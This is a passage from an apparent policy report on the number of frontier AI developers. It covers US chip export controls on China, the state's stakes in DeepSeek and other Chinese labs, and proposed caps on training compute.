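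Few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by mid-August 2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by mid-August. The Chinese government caused much of the delay, as it wants developers to use Chinese chips and approves each import separately.

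Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the total. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that in its latest quarter the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. The $2.4 billion was 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers worldwide. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped the shipments, although the American licences still allowed them, and had left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast.

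The difference between approved and delivered chips is large enough to change the number of developers. Suppose all 880,000 approved chips were H200s and ran for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, a typical rate in training. They would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, six times the training compute of Grok 4. If Grok 4 were the leader and k = 3, that would be enough for 18 frontier developers, while 90,000 chips would be enough for one. But if the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the approved chips would now support two developers, and the delivered chips would not support any.

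### The November rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies can also use American chips outside China, by renting them in foreign data centers or installing them at foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023 the rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement on 31 May because of concern that Chinese AI companies might have acquired high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). At the July hearing Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained that the guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through loopholes or smuggling.

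Renting chips was a bigger gap in the controls, because the company that owned them did not have to be Chinese. On 15 November, BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and the rule took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main changes.

The first limit applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence for chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. With that many chips, a developer would need about 19 months to repeat the training run for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Linked data centers count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by spreading a single training run across them. It could still serve customers by renting small amounts of computing power at unconnected sites, because that work is easy to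 divide.

The second change requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. It also formally repeals most of President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide chip licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced.

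### How a chip shortage should reduce the number

Under the k rule with k = 3, if the leading American developer trains with 9 units of compute, each Chinese developer needs at least 3 units to count as a frontier developer. If China has 12 units, it can support at most four frontier developers. If export controls cut its supply to 5 units, it can support only one.

These are upper limits, and the number of developers depends on how the chips are divided. Four developers with 3 units each would all qualify, but if one had 6 units and the others had 2 each, only one would. With a supply of 5 units, two equal developers would have 2.5 each and neither would qualify. A government that wanted to keep a frontier developer during a shortage would therefore have a reason to concentrate its chips.

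If Chinese developers became efficient enough to get twice as much capability from each unit of computing power, each would need 1.5 units instead of 3, and a supply of 5 units would support three developers instead of one. The controls therefore reduce the number of developers only if they cut supply faster than efficiency gains reduce the amount each developer needs.

### Chinese developers before the controls and now

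By October 2022, at least six Chinese organisations had trained models with more than 100 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size): Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, the server maker Inspur, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) with Tsinghua University. Probably none of the six was a frontier developer, even by a generous definition. Zhipu and Tsinghua released GLM-130B in August 2022, and it was about as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had published more than two years earlier. Google had trained its PaLM model with about eight times as much compute as GLM-130B.

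In late 2026 China still has no frontier developer by the strictest count, but between one and five companies come close, depending on how large a lag is allowed. Moonshot has the strongest claim, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax also qualify if the limit is around eight months. Of these five, only Alibaba and Z.ai were among the six that had built very large models by October 2022.

*Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) lists the electronics maker Xiaomi among the companies that have released models with more than a trillion parameters. At least by this measure, American controls did not stop new Chinese developers from entering.

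The comparison cannot show what would have happened without the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and investors then put large sums into language models around the world. China might have more developers today, or better ones, if its companies had been able to buy the same chips as their American rivals.

Chinese models trail American ones by only seven or eight months, but Grok 4 was trained with 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, a gap equal to more than two years of growth in the largest training runs. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips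 than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

A single site is an imperfect measure of a country's total, since China may have more chips spread across smaller data centers. But if the largest American developer used all of Colossus 2 for one training run, a Chinese developer with all of Horinger would have about a fifth of what it needed under the k rule.

### Why the number did not fall

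Stockpiles, foreign data centers, smuggling and domestic production can explain how Chinese developers had access to chips. The developers also built good models with relatively few chips, which only better methods and copying can explain.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the leading developers used about 37% as much compute seven or eight months ago as they do now. A Chinese developer that far behind should therefore need about 37% of the leader's current compute. Alibaba used about 3% of Grok 4's, a twelfth of the expected amount. Part of the difference is that all developers learn to train models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That would account for a factor of two and leave a factor of six for better Chinese methods, copying and errors in the estimates.

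DeepSeek's V3 model is good evidence that better methods can reduce the computation needed to train a model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek released V3 five months later and matched or beat Llama on most of the tests it reported, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or one eleventh as much. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. It published these methods, so other developers could check and adopt them.

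Copying a stronger model could have a similar effect, because distillation gives a developer worked examples of good answers that would otherwise take many more experiments to produce. In April, Mast and House Intelligence Committee chair Rick Crawford (2026) named distillation as one of three ways China gets around export controls, along with smuggling and remote access. Their statement followed a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot check the evidence behind it. Copying is probably only part of the explanation, as Chan's testimony suggested.

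Legal purchases of H800s and H20s help explain how Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier while using few chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. About 4,300 H800s could complete Qwen3-Max's larger training run in 100 days. Several companies could acquire that many, and the early controls left them a year to do so. Legal H20s also freed better chips for training. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the H20 had played a significant role in DeepSeek's rise, although V3 was trained on the older H800.

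Stockpiles matter less every year, because old chips fall behind new ones and eventually break. Rented computing power is probably more important for recent models. A foreign data center can offer thousands of Blackwell chips in one place, with technical support and without a smuggler's markup. Moolenaar says in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years, but he does not say how much computing power Chinese developers rented.

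Smuggling is also hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would exceed the number of H200s implied by Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter, but the range is too wide to be a strong basis for judging how important smuggling is. Chips that arrive in small batches are also harder to combine into one large training cluster.

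Domestic chips probably explain little of the early record, because Huawei could not make enough of them. They matter more now. Chang cites a report by the brokerage Donghai Securities that Chinese developers are adapting their newest models to run fully on domestic chips. But switching to a new chip is much harder for training a model than for running one, because a training run can fail if thousands of chips do not work together reliably for weeks.

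The government also enforced the controls less strictly than it could have. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that the department had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

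The evidence suggests that the controls did not reduce the number of Chinese frontier developers, because several Chinese companies could still get a few thousand good chips, which was enough. The exact share of chips that came from each source is uncertain, and the table lists evidence that would help to determine it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Earlier stocks | Developers with many H800s fall behind as those chips age, while newer companies do not |
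| Rented foreign data centers | Chinese training runs shrink or slow after the February 2027 deadline |
| Smuggling | Seizures rise, and banned chips sell in China for little more than their American price |
| Domestic chips | A developer trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, and outsiders can confirm it |
| Efficiency | Other developers reproduce the results from published methods, with the same compute and no copied data |
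| Copying from American models | Progress slows after American companies cut off access, especially on tasks where their models had led |

The deadline for foreign data centers is the most useful test of the controls' effect, because it affects companies that rent chips and largely spares those that own them. If both groups of Chinese developers slow down together, another cause is more likely. A good comparison would need records of what each company rented before the rule, which the licence applications due by February may provide. The effect could take a year to appear, since most of the training for models released in early 2027 will already be finished.

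### The case that the controls will work later

The best argument for patience with the controls is that they matter more as training runs grow. A few thousand chips were enough in 2024, but leading developers now plan for hundreds of thousands. If China's chip supply starts at 12 units and triples every year, while the amount each frontier developer needs starts at 3 units and grows fivefold a year, China can support four frontier developers at first, two after a year, one after two years and none after three, even though its supply has grown 27-fold.

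The restrictions on chipmaking machines also work slowly. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so its factories depend on older equipment that produces fewer usable chips. They also need foreign parts and maintenance, and high-bandwidth memory may become scarce as stocks from before December 2024 run out. The MATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would tighten the limits on machines and press allied countries to do the same. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast, the committee's chairman, says that without this equipment China probably cannot make its own advanced chips for years.

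AI research may come to depend more on computing power. If AI systems do most of the experiments, a developer with ten times as many chips as a rival can run far more experiments and find efficient methods sooner. The developer may also keep its best models for internal use, which would leave less for others to distil. The methods that helped Chinese developers keep up would then become less useful just as the gap in chips grew.

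This argument depends on China's chip supply growing more slowly than the leader's training runs, and the United States could speed up that growth by selling China more chips. Critics of the H200 licences who testified in January did not think China was about to overtake the United States, but Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that they feared wider access to American chips would change this. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block such sales and would ban Blackwell sales to China for two years. His committee approved it by 42 votes to two, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), but it has not become law.

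### The case that the controls helped China's chip industry

Before the controls, Chinese developers had little reason to buy Huawei chips, because Nvidia's were faster and nearly all AI software already worked on them. The controls gave Huawei and its Chinese rivals customers who could not get anything better. Those customers paid for new chips, found their faults and rewrote software to run on them. A developer that has moved its software has less reason to return to Nvidia.

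Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The US government's decision to allow H200 sales to China did not restore that share. Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s in August, built largely for Chinese customers. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the chips came too late because Chinese products had already taken over the market.

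But market share is a poor measure of how much computing power China has. If a country imports 20 units and makes 1, and then loses its imports and makes 5, its supply has fallen by three-quarters even though its chip industry has grown fivefold. The controls could therefore have helped Huawei while hurting every Chinese AI developer. Beijing also wanted to replace foreign chips well before 2022 and blocked many H200 imports itself, so American policy only partly explains Huawei's new customers.

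Which effect matters more for the number of developers depends on how soon AI becomes transformative. China's chip factories are limited mainly by their machines, and extra customers cannot fix that quickly. If AI becomes transformative within two or three years, the chip shortage will probably still be serious, and China will have fewer well-equipped developers than under free trade. If it takes ten years, China's protected chip industry may have learned to make enough chips for all the country's developers, and the United States would then have lost its main way to restrict their number.

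### Developers in other countries

The controls also affect countries that neither side is trying to exclude from AI. No developer in the five countries covered by the November rule is near the frontier, so the rule does not reduce the current number of frontier developers, but it could make it harder for one of these countries' developers to reach the frontier. A Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs a licence to buy advanced chips for a data center at home, while an American company can build one there under the exemption. The easiest choice for a local developer is to rent computing power from the American company and depend on a foreign supplier that may also be a competitor.

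Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia the most exposed (iNews24, 2026). Data centers that lose Chinese customers might offer local developers lower prices for a while, but investors would have less reason to build more.

Access to chips also depends on relations with Washington. In July the Trump administration made it easier to send Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, four months before it added the licence requirement for Malaysia and the others. A new developer would need to spend billions of dollars on chips over several years, and investors may hesitate to fund one when the rules can change that fast.

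Many developers in these countries adapt existing models instead. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, built a 2025 version of its SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting a model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch, and the controls do little to prevent it, but the resulting model is still derived from Qwen.

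## How the Chinese state directs its AI developers

The Chinese state holds small stakes in several competing AI developers rather than backing a single champion, and it steers all of them through its control over chip imports, foreign takeovers and public releases. Its influence grew in 2026, most visibly at DeepSeek, but the number of Chinese companies building their own models kept rising.

In 2017, Beijing adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) says that Washington has largely come to see Chinese AI as the product of a state plan. The science ministry also began naming "AI national champions" in 2017, starting with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech recognition company iFlytek, and had named 15 by 2019. But it gave them different fields, such as medical imaging for Tencent, and most were private companies (Cheng and Lim, 2025, *Unpacking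 the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*). Of the five Chinese developers now closest to the frontier, only Alibaba was on the list, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not exist yet.

### Money, chips and permission

State investors usually take minority stakes. Cheng and Lim studied company constitutions and contracts and found that the state influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares while founders run the business. The central government launched a national AI fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Cities also invest. In January 2026, Shanghai state investors joined a funding round for StepFun, a local start-up that trains its own models. This money helps developers cover their costs, so it has probably increased the number of developers so far.

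The government steers computing power more by region than by company. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes East Data, West Computing, a programme that began in 2022. It puts data centers in places such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap, and state and private companies compete to use them. Some cities also subsidise the rent for computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, which help small developers most. Beijing could use import approvals to favour a single developer by letting only that developer buy Nvidia's chips, but it has let at least two rivals, ByteDance and Tencent, receive H200s.

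Pressure to buy Chinese chips can hold developers back. This pressure includes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked data centers to move away from Nvidia, according to Yu. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after repeated failures. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the same newspaper. If every Chinese developer faces the same pressure, they may all fall further behind American developers without falling behind one another.

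China has also required approval for public chatbots since August 2023. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces the system to 2022 rules that made companies register their recommendation algorithms. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of everything their models produced, which was effectively impossible. Researchers objected, Baidu and others lobbied, and the final rules in July were milder. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, many of them built on another company's model.

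These rules mainly concern political content, and a company can train a model or use it internally without approval. China's experience is some evidence that a licensing regime need not reduce the number of developers. But the tests in the American bills would cover more dangerous abilities and might block more models.

### Manus and foreign money

In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore earlier that year, but Chinese regulators still claimed authority over the sale and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it. Lin writes that China had never before used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed purchase. By October Manus was independent again, had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek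 Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

Manus built its agents on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, so its sale would not have changed the number of frontier developers. The case matters more as a precedent. If Moonshot or MiniMax ran out of money, its owners probably could not sell it to an American company, even if they moved it abroad first. They would have to find a Chinese buyer, get a state rescue or close the company. Beijing's policy therefore prevents foreign companies from absorbing Chinese developers, but makes a domestic merger more likely when one fails. It could also discourage founders from starting companies in China, since they have one less way to cash out.

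Chinese developers are also losing foreign investors. Chinese start-ups have often raised money abroad through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of company records, reports that StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, as regulators put pressure on such arrangements, and that Moonshot was considering the same step. The United States limits these investments too, and Peng notes that it issued its first fine for one, a robotics deal, in October. Developers that lose foreign investors have to rely more on China's large technology companies and the state.

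The Carnegie Endowment notes that regulation and censorship shield Chinese companies from their main Western competitors in China. Chinese developers therefore share most of the country's AI revenue among themselves, which lets the market support more of them.

### Who owns the start-ups

WireScreen traced the owners of five leading start-ups on 6 August 2026, before DeepSeek's second funding round. Its ownership percentages are mostly for each start-up's main Chinese company, because offshore parent companies do not have to publish their owners in China. The percentages for MiniMax cover the whole group.

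| Start-up | Founders' position | Share traced to the state | Technology companies that have invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28% | Tencent, JD.com, NetEase |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1% | Tencent, Alibaba |
| StepFun | New ownership records pending | Shanghai state investors, share unknown | Tencent |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie has most votes with under a quarter of the shares | No figure | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
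| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan |

WireScreen found that 18 government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. It traced each of the company's 13 direct shareholders, none of which is a government body, back to its ultimate owners. The largest government holder is the national pension fund, with 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau, with 2.7%. The smallest have about 0.1% each.

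These holdings are weak evidence that the state controls Moonshot. The pension fund holds about two-fifths of the total and presumably wants a good return. The other 17 bodies belong to different cities and levels of government, and they invested through funds whose managers normally make the decisions. Yang still holds a majority of the Beijing company.

Tencent has invested in all five start-ups, although it trains its own models and competes with them. An owner of several competitors can profit by merging them, which would reduce the number of developers, but Tencent controls none of the five, and its DeepSeek shares carry no votes. The government has also blocked such a merger before. In 2021 its competition regulator stopped Tencent from merging Huya and DouYu, China's two biggest game-streaming sites, although Tencent already held large stakes in both.

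### DeepSeek's investors and chips

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company took no outside investment until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*), so Liang could give models away and put off profits without persuading any investors. Political leaders still noticed the company, and in February 2025, a month after its R1 model became famous, Liang had a prominent seat at Xi Jinping's meeting with private business leaders.

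*DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) reports that rising computing costs then forced DeepSeek to reconsider outside money. By early June 2026 it was in advanced talks with the national AI fund, which was expected to lead a round of about $7 billion. DeepSeek was moving closer to the state more because it was short of chips than out of political loyalty. Lin writes that it preferred state-backed investors that could provide access to computing power over investors offering only cash.

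The state fund put in about 980 million yuan, under 2% of the round, and did not lead it in the end. Liang supplied 20 billion yuan himself. The other outside investors paid into a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The state fund bought its 0.28% stake directly, which made it the only outside investor with a vote. Liang could easily outvote it, so DeepSeek lost very little independence in the first round.

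The second round raised twice as much money in total and far more from the state. The table's figures for that round come mainly from *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), an article on the technology site 智东西 that relays reporting by The Information.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Liang's own money | 20 billion yuan | None reported |
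| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| The battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | $52–59 billion | About $92 billion |

State investors provided 27% of DeepSeek's new money, or about 28 billion yuan. The company was worth 615.5 billion yuan, so they bought less than 5% of it. The business newspaper article *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the second-round investors again got no votes. Liang's own stake fell to roughly two-thirds.

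DeepSeek also bargained from a strong position. It vetted its investors and refused nearly all requests for better terms, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). One state investor did not take part because its rules barred it from investing through this kind of partnership. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan but is missing from 杨's list of the partnership's 31 new members, so it probably bought shares directly again and kept its vote.

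But some of the new shareholders control things DeepSeek needs. China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, run large networks of data centers. Another investor, the state-owned chipmaker SMIC, manufactures Huawei's AI chips. DeepSeek may well listen to these companies even though they cannot vote, which makes the second round a bigger loss of independence than the first.

DeepSeek's planned listing would give regulators more influence over it. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) reports that the company has hired CITIC Securities, a state-backed firm that also invested in the second round, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. The shares could start trading early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Selling shares to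 the public would make DeepSeek less dependent on any one investor, but regulators can stop a listing. In 2020 they halted a $37 billion share sale by the payments company Ant Group soon after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. DeepSeek therefore has good reason to avoid quarrels with officials until it lists.

DeepSeek has meanwhile adapted its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several programming tools. In December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said it wanted to help more teams use Chinese chips, the state-run Global Times reported (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026).

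Commercial need may explain the work equally well. Shan and Patel (2026) describe it in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* as a trade between a developer that cannot buy enough computing power and a chipmaker that needs a leading developer to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. That would protect DeepSeek from American export controls but leave it dependent on a supplier that also trains its own models.

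DeepSeek has not reached that point yet. The December code is only for running a finished model, not for training one. DeepSeek still wants Nvidia's best chips, and their rising price was one reason it doubled the size of its second round.

### New developers and old ones that gave up

The Information likened the phone and car maker Xiaomi to Apple, the delivery company Meituan to DoorDash, and the game studio miHoYo to Epic Games. These three newcomers can pay for AI out of their other businesses, as Google and Meta do. Meituan is building its own models and has also invested in a rival, DeepSeek.

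Researchers are also leaving large companies to start new ones. Peng reports that Hu Han, a former core engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan models, was raising money in October at a target valuation of several hundred million dollars. That is less than 1% of DeepSeek's value, so Hu's start-up is far from being able to pay for frontier training.

Staying near the frontier has been harder than entering. In 2024 commentators usually counted six leading Chinese start-ups, including 01.AI and Baichuan. Early in 2025 01.AI stopped trying to train the largest models, and Baichuan turned to medicine. The government closed neither company. Both faced much richer competitors in a price war that began in May 2024. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within days.

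The price war has continued, and in 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%. If every developer did the same and customers doubled their use, revenue would fall by half, and a market that had supported six developers would support three. Competition could therefore reduce the number of Chinese developers even if the state kept encouraging new ones.

### The case for managed competition

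China will probably keep several AI developers if its leaders gain more from competition among them than from controlling one. In The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares the Chinese state to the owner of a digital platform because the state attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. Zhang thinks the national AI fund wanted a stake in DeepSeek so that DeepSeek's popular models would work well on Chinese chips, which would help the whole industry.

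The fund's spending supports this view. It has put about 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek across both rounds, or 3% of its initial 60 billion. A government that had chosen DeepSeek as its only champion would probably have invested much more. Yu calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism" and quotes an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

Local governments would make it hard for Beijing to change course. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments that back AI companies, each hoping to claim credit for the next DeepSeek. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as a reason for the province's investments. If Beijing wanted StepFun to merge with a company in another city, Shanghai could lose jobs, tax revenue and prestige. Its officials could delay the merger or lend StepFun enough money to stay independent.

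The Chinese government also has reason to doubt its ability to pick which AI developers will succeed. It did not plan DeepSeek's success, and Carnegie describes China's leaders as seemingly surprised by it. If the government had given all its money and chips to the national champions it chose in 2017, DeepSeek might never have been able to overtake them.

### The case for a gradual pull toward the state

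Lin, who describes the competition in most detail, also thinks that Beijing eventually takes charge of the winners. Ant and Alibaba grew with little interference until their power began to worry the government, which then stopped Ant's listing and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. DeepSeek has moved from private money to state investors and from Nvidia chips towards Huawei's. In 2025 Beijing also began a campaign in AI and other industries against "involution", competition so fierce that it destroys everyone's profits.

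A shortage of chips could lead the Chinese state to reduce the number of developers, because it may have to concentrate chips to keep even one developer at the frontier. Officials can accept spreading chips across many developers while AI is one important industry among many, but they might reconsider if they expected it to become transformative within a year or two.

Beijing could concentrate chips in one developer without a merger or a seizure, by approving Nvidia imports for DeepSeek alone and telling Huawei to fill DeepSeek's orders first. The other developers could keep their names, staff and customers but would have to train smaller models. Some might start adapting DeepSeek's open weights, which would end their own model lineages. DeepSeek would be an obvious choice because it already works with Huawei and has state-owned data center operators among its shareholders.

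The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy gives some evidence that control will tighten. Since 2017, Beijing has loosened its rules when it felt behind the United States and tightened them when it felt strong. It cracked down on technology companies from 2020, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and relaxed after ChatGPT showed how far behind they were in language models. If this pattern holds, DeepSeek's success should lead to more control, but a weak economy gives Beijing a reason to regulate its companies lightly. Carnegie therefore considers Beijing's next move unusually hard to predict.

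Managed competition explains the events of 2026 better than concentration does. State investors have backed at least four of the five leading start-ups, and new developers have kept entering. The state's growing influence has changed whom the developers depend on but has not reduced their number. The case for concentration rests mainly on a forecast of what Beijing would do if the chip shortage worsened. An early sign of this would be a very large training run by one company, using chips that officials had denied to its rivals.

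### The precedent of electric cars

China's electric car industry shows that the number of state-backed companies can fall sharply without leaving a single dominant one. Subsidies and local investment helped create about 500 registered makers by 2019, although many never built cars in large numbers. Beijing gradually cut its purchase subsidies and ended them in 2022, and by 2023 only about 100 makers remained. Local governments rescued some of the weaker ones. When NIO ran short of cash in 2020, investors led by the city of Hefei agreed to invest 7 billion yuan, and the company survived. Beijing still considers the industry to have too many factories, and Lin writes that it has spent years trying to reduce the excess with limited success.

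## Caps on training compute

No government has yet limited the computing power that AI developers may use to train a model, or the chips they may hold. Such a cap could increase the number of frontier developers by holding back the leaders, but a cap that exempts a favoured project could leave a country with only one frontier developer.

### What the proposals would limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early proposal for a cap on training compute, and it borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later proposals differ greatly in how much compute they would allow.

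*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two ceilings on compute. Developers could use at most 10^27 FLOP to train a model and could run an AI system at no more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Countries would impose these limits separately at first. An international agency would later oversee them and could lower the ceiling as methods improved. When Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, published the proposal in March 2025, nobody had used 10^27 FLOP to train a model. If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they passed that limit around the end of 2025 and now use nearly five times as much.

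The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a much lower ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP worldwide, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Developers could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data center.

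The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make developers state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bill contains no FLOP limit, but computing power is an input, so CAISI could presumably use this authority to cap it. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. The sponsors' outline includes civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

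Another approach is to limit the share of its computing power that a company can spend on making AI more capable, including training and experiments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a limit of 15%. Their example company spends 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

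| Proposal | Where it applies | Limit | Fixed or moving | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Nationally, then internationally | 10^27 FLOP for training, 10^20 FLOP a second for running | Fixed at first, then adjustable | Training and running models |
| Scher and colleagues | Internationally, led by the United States and China | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of old ones | Fixed unless the treaty's governing bodies change it | Training, research and where chips are kept |
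| SAFE AI Act draft | United States | No number | Moving, under CAISI's supervision | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development |
| Larsen and Dean | Companies that volunteer, or countries that require it | 15% of a company's compute | Moves with the company's total | Research and training that improve capabilities |

### Six developers under a cap

Suppose six developers have compute budgets of 8, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0.6 units. With k = 3, a frontier developer needs at least 2.7 units, so three qualify. If the law then limits every training run to 1.5 units, the minimum drops to 0.5 units and all six qualify.

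If the government exempts the largest developer as a state-approved project, the bar returns to 2.7 units. Nobody else may use more than 1.5, so the project is the only frontier developer.

| Rule | Largest run | Bar | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Cap of 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Cap of 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cap of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Cap of 1.5, 8-unit developer exempt | 8 | 2.7 | 1 |
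| Cap of 1.5, 4-unit developer exempt | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |

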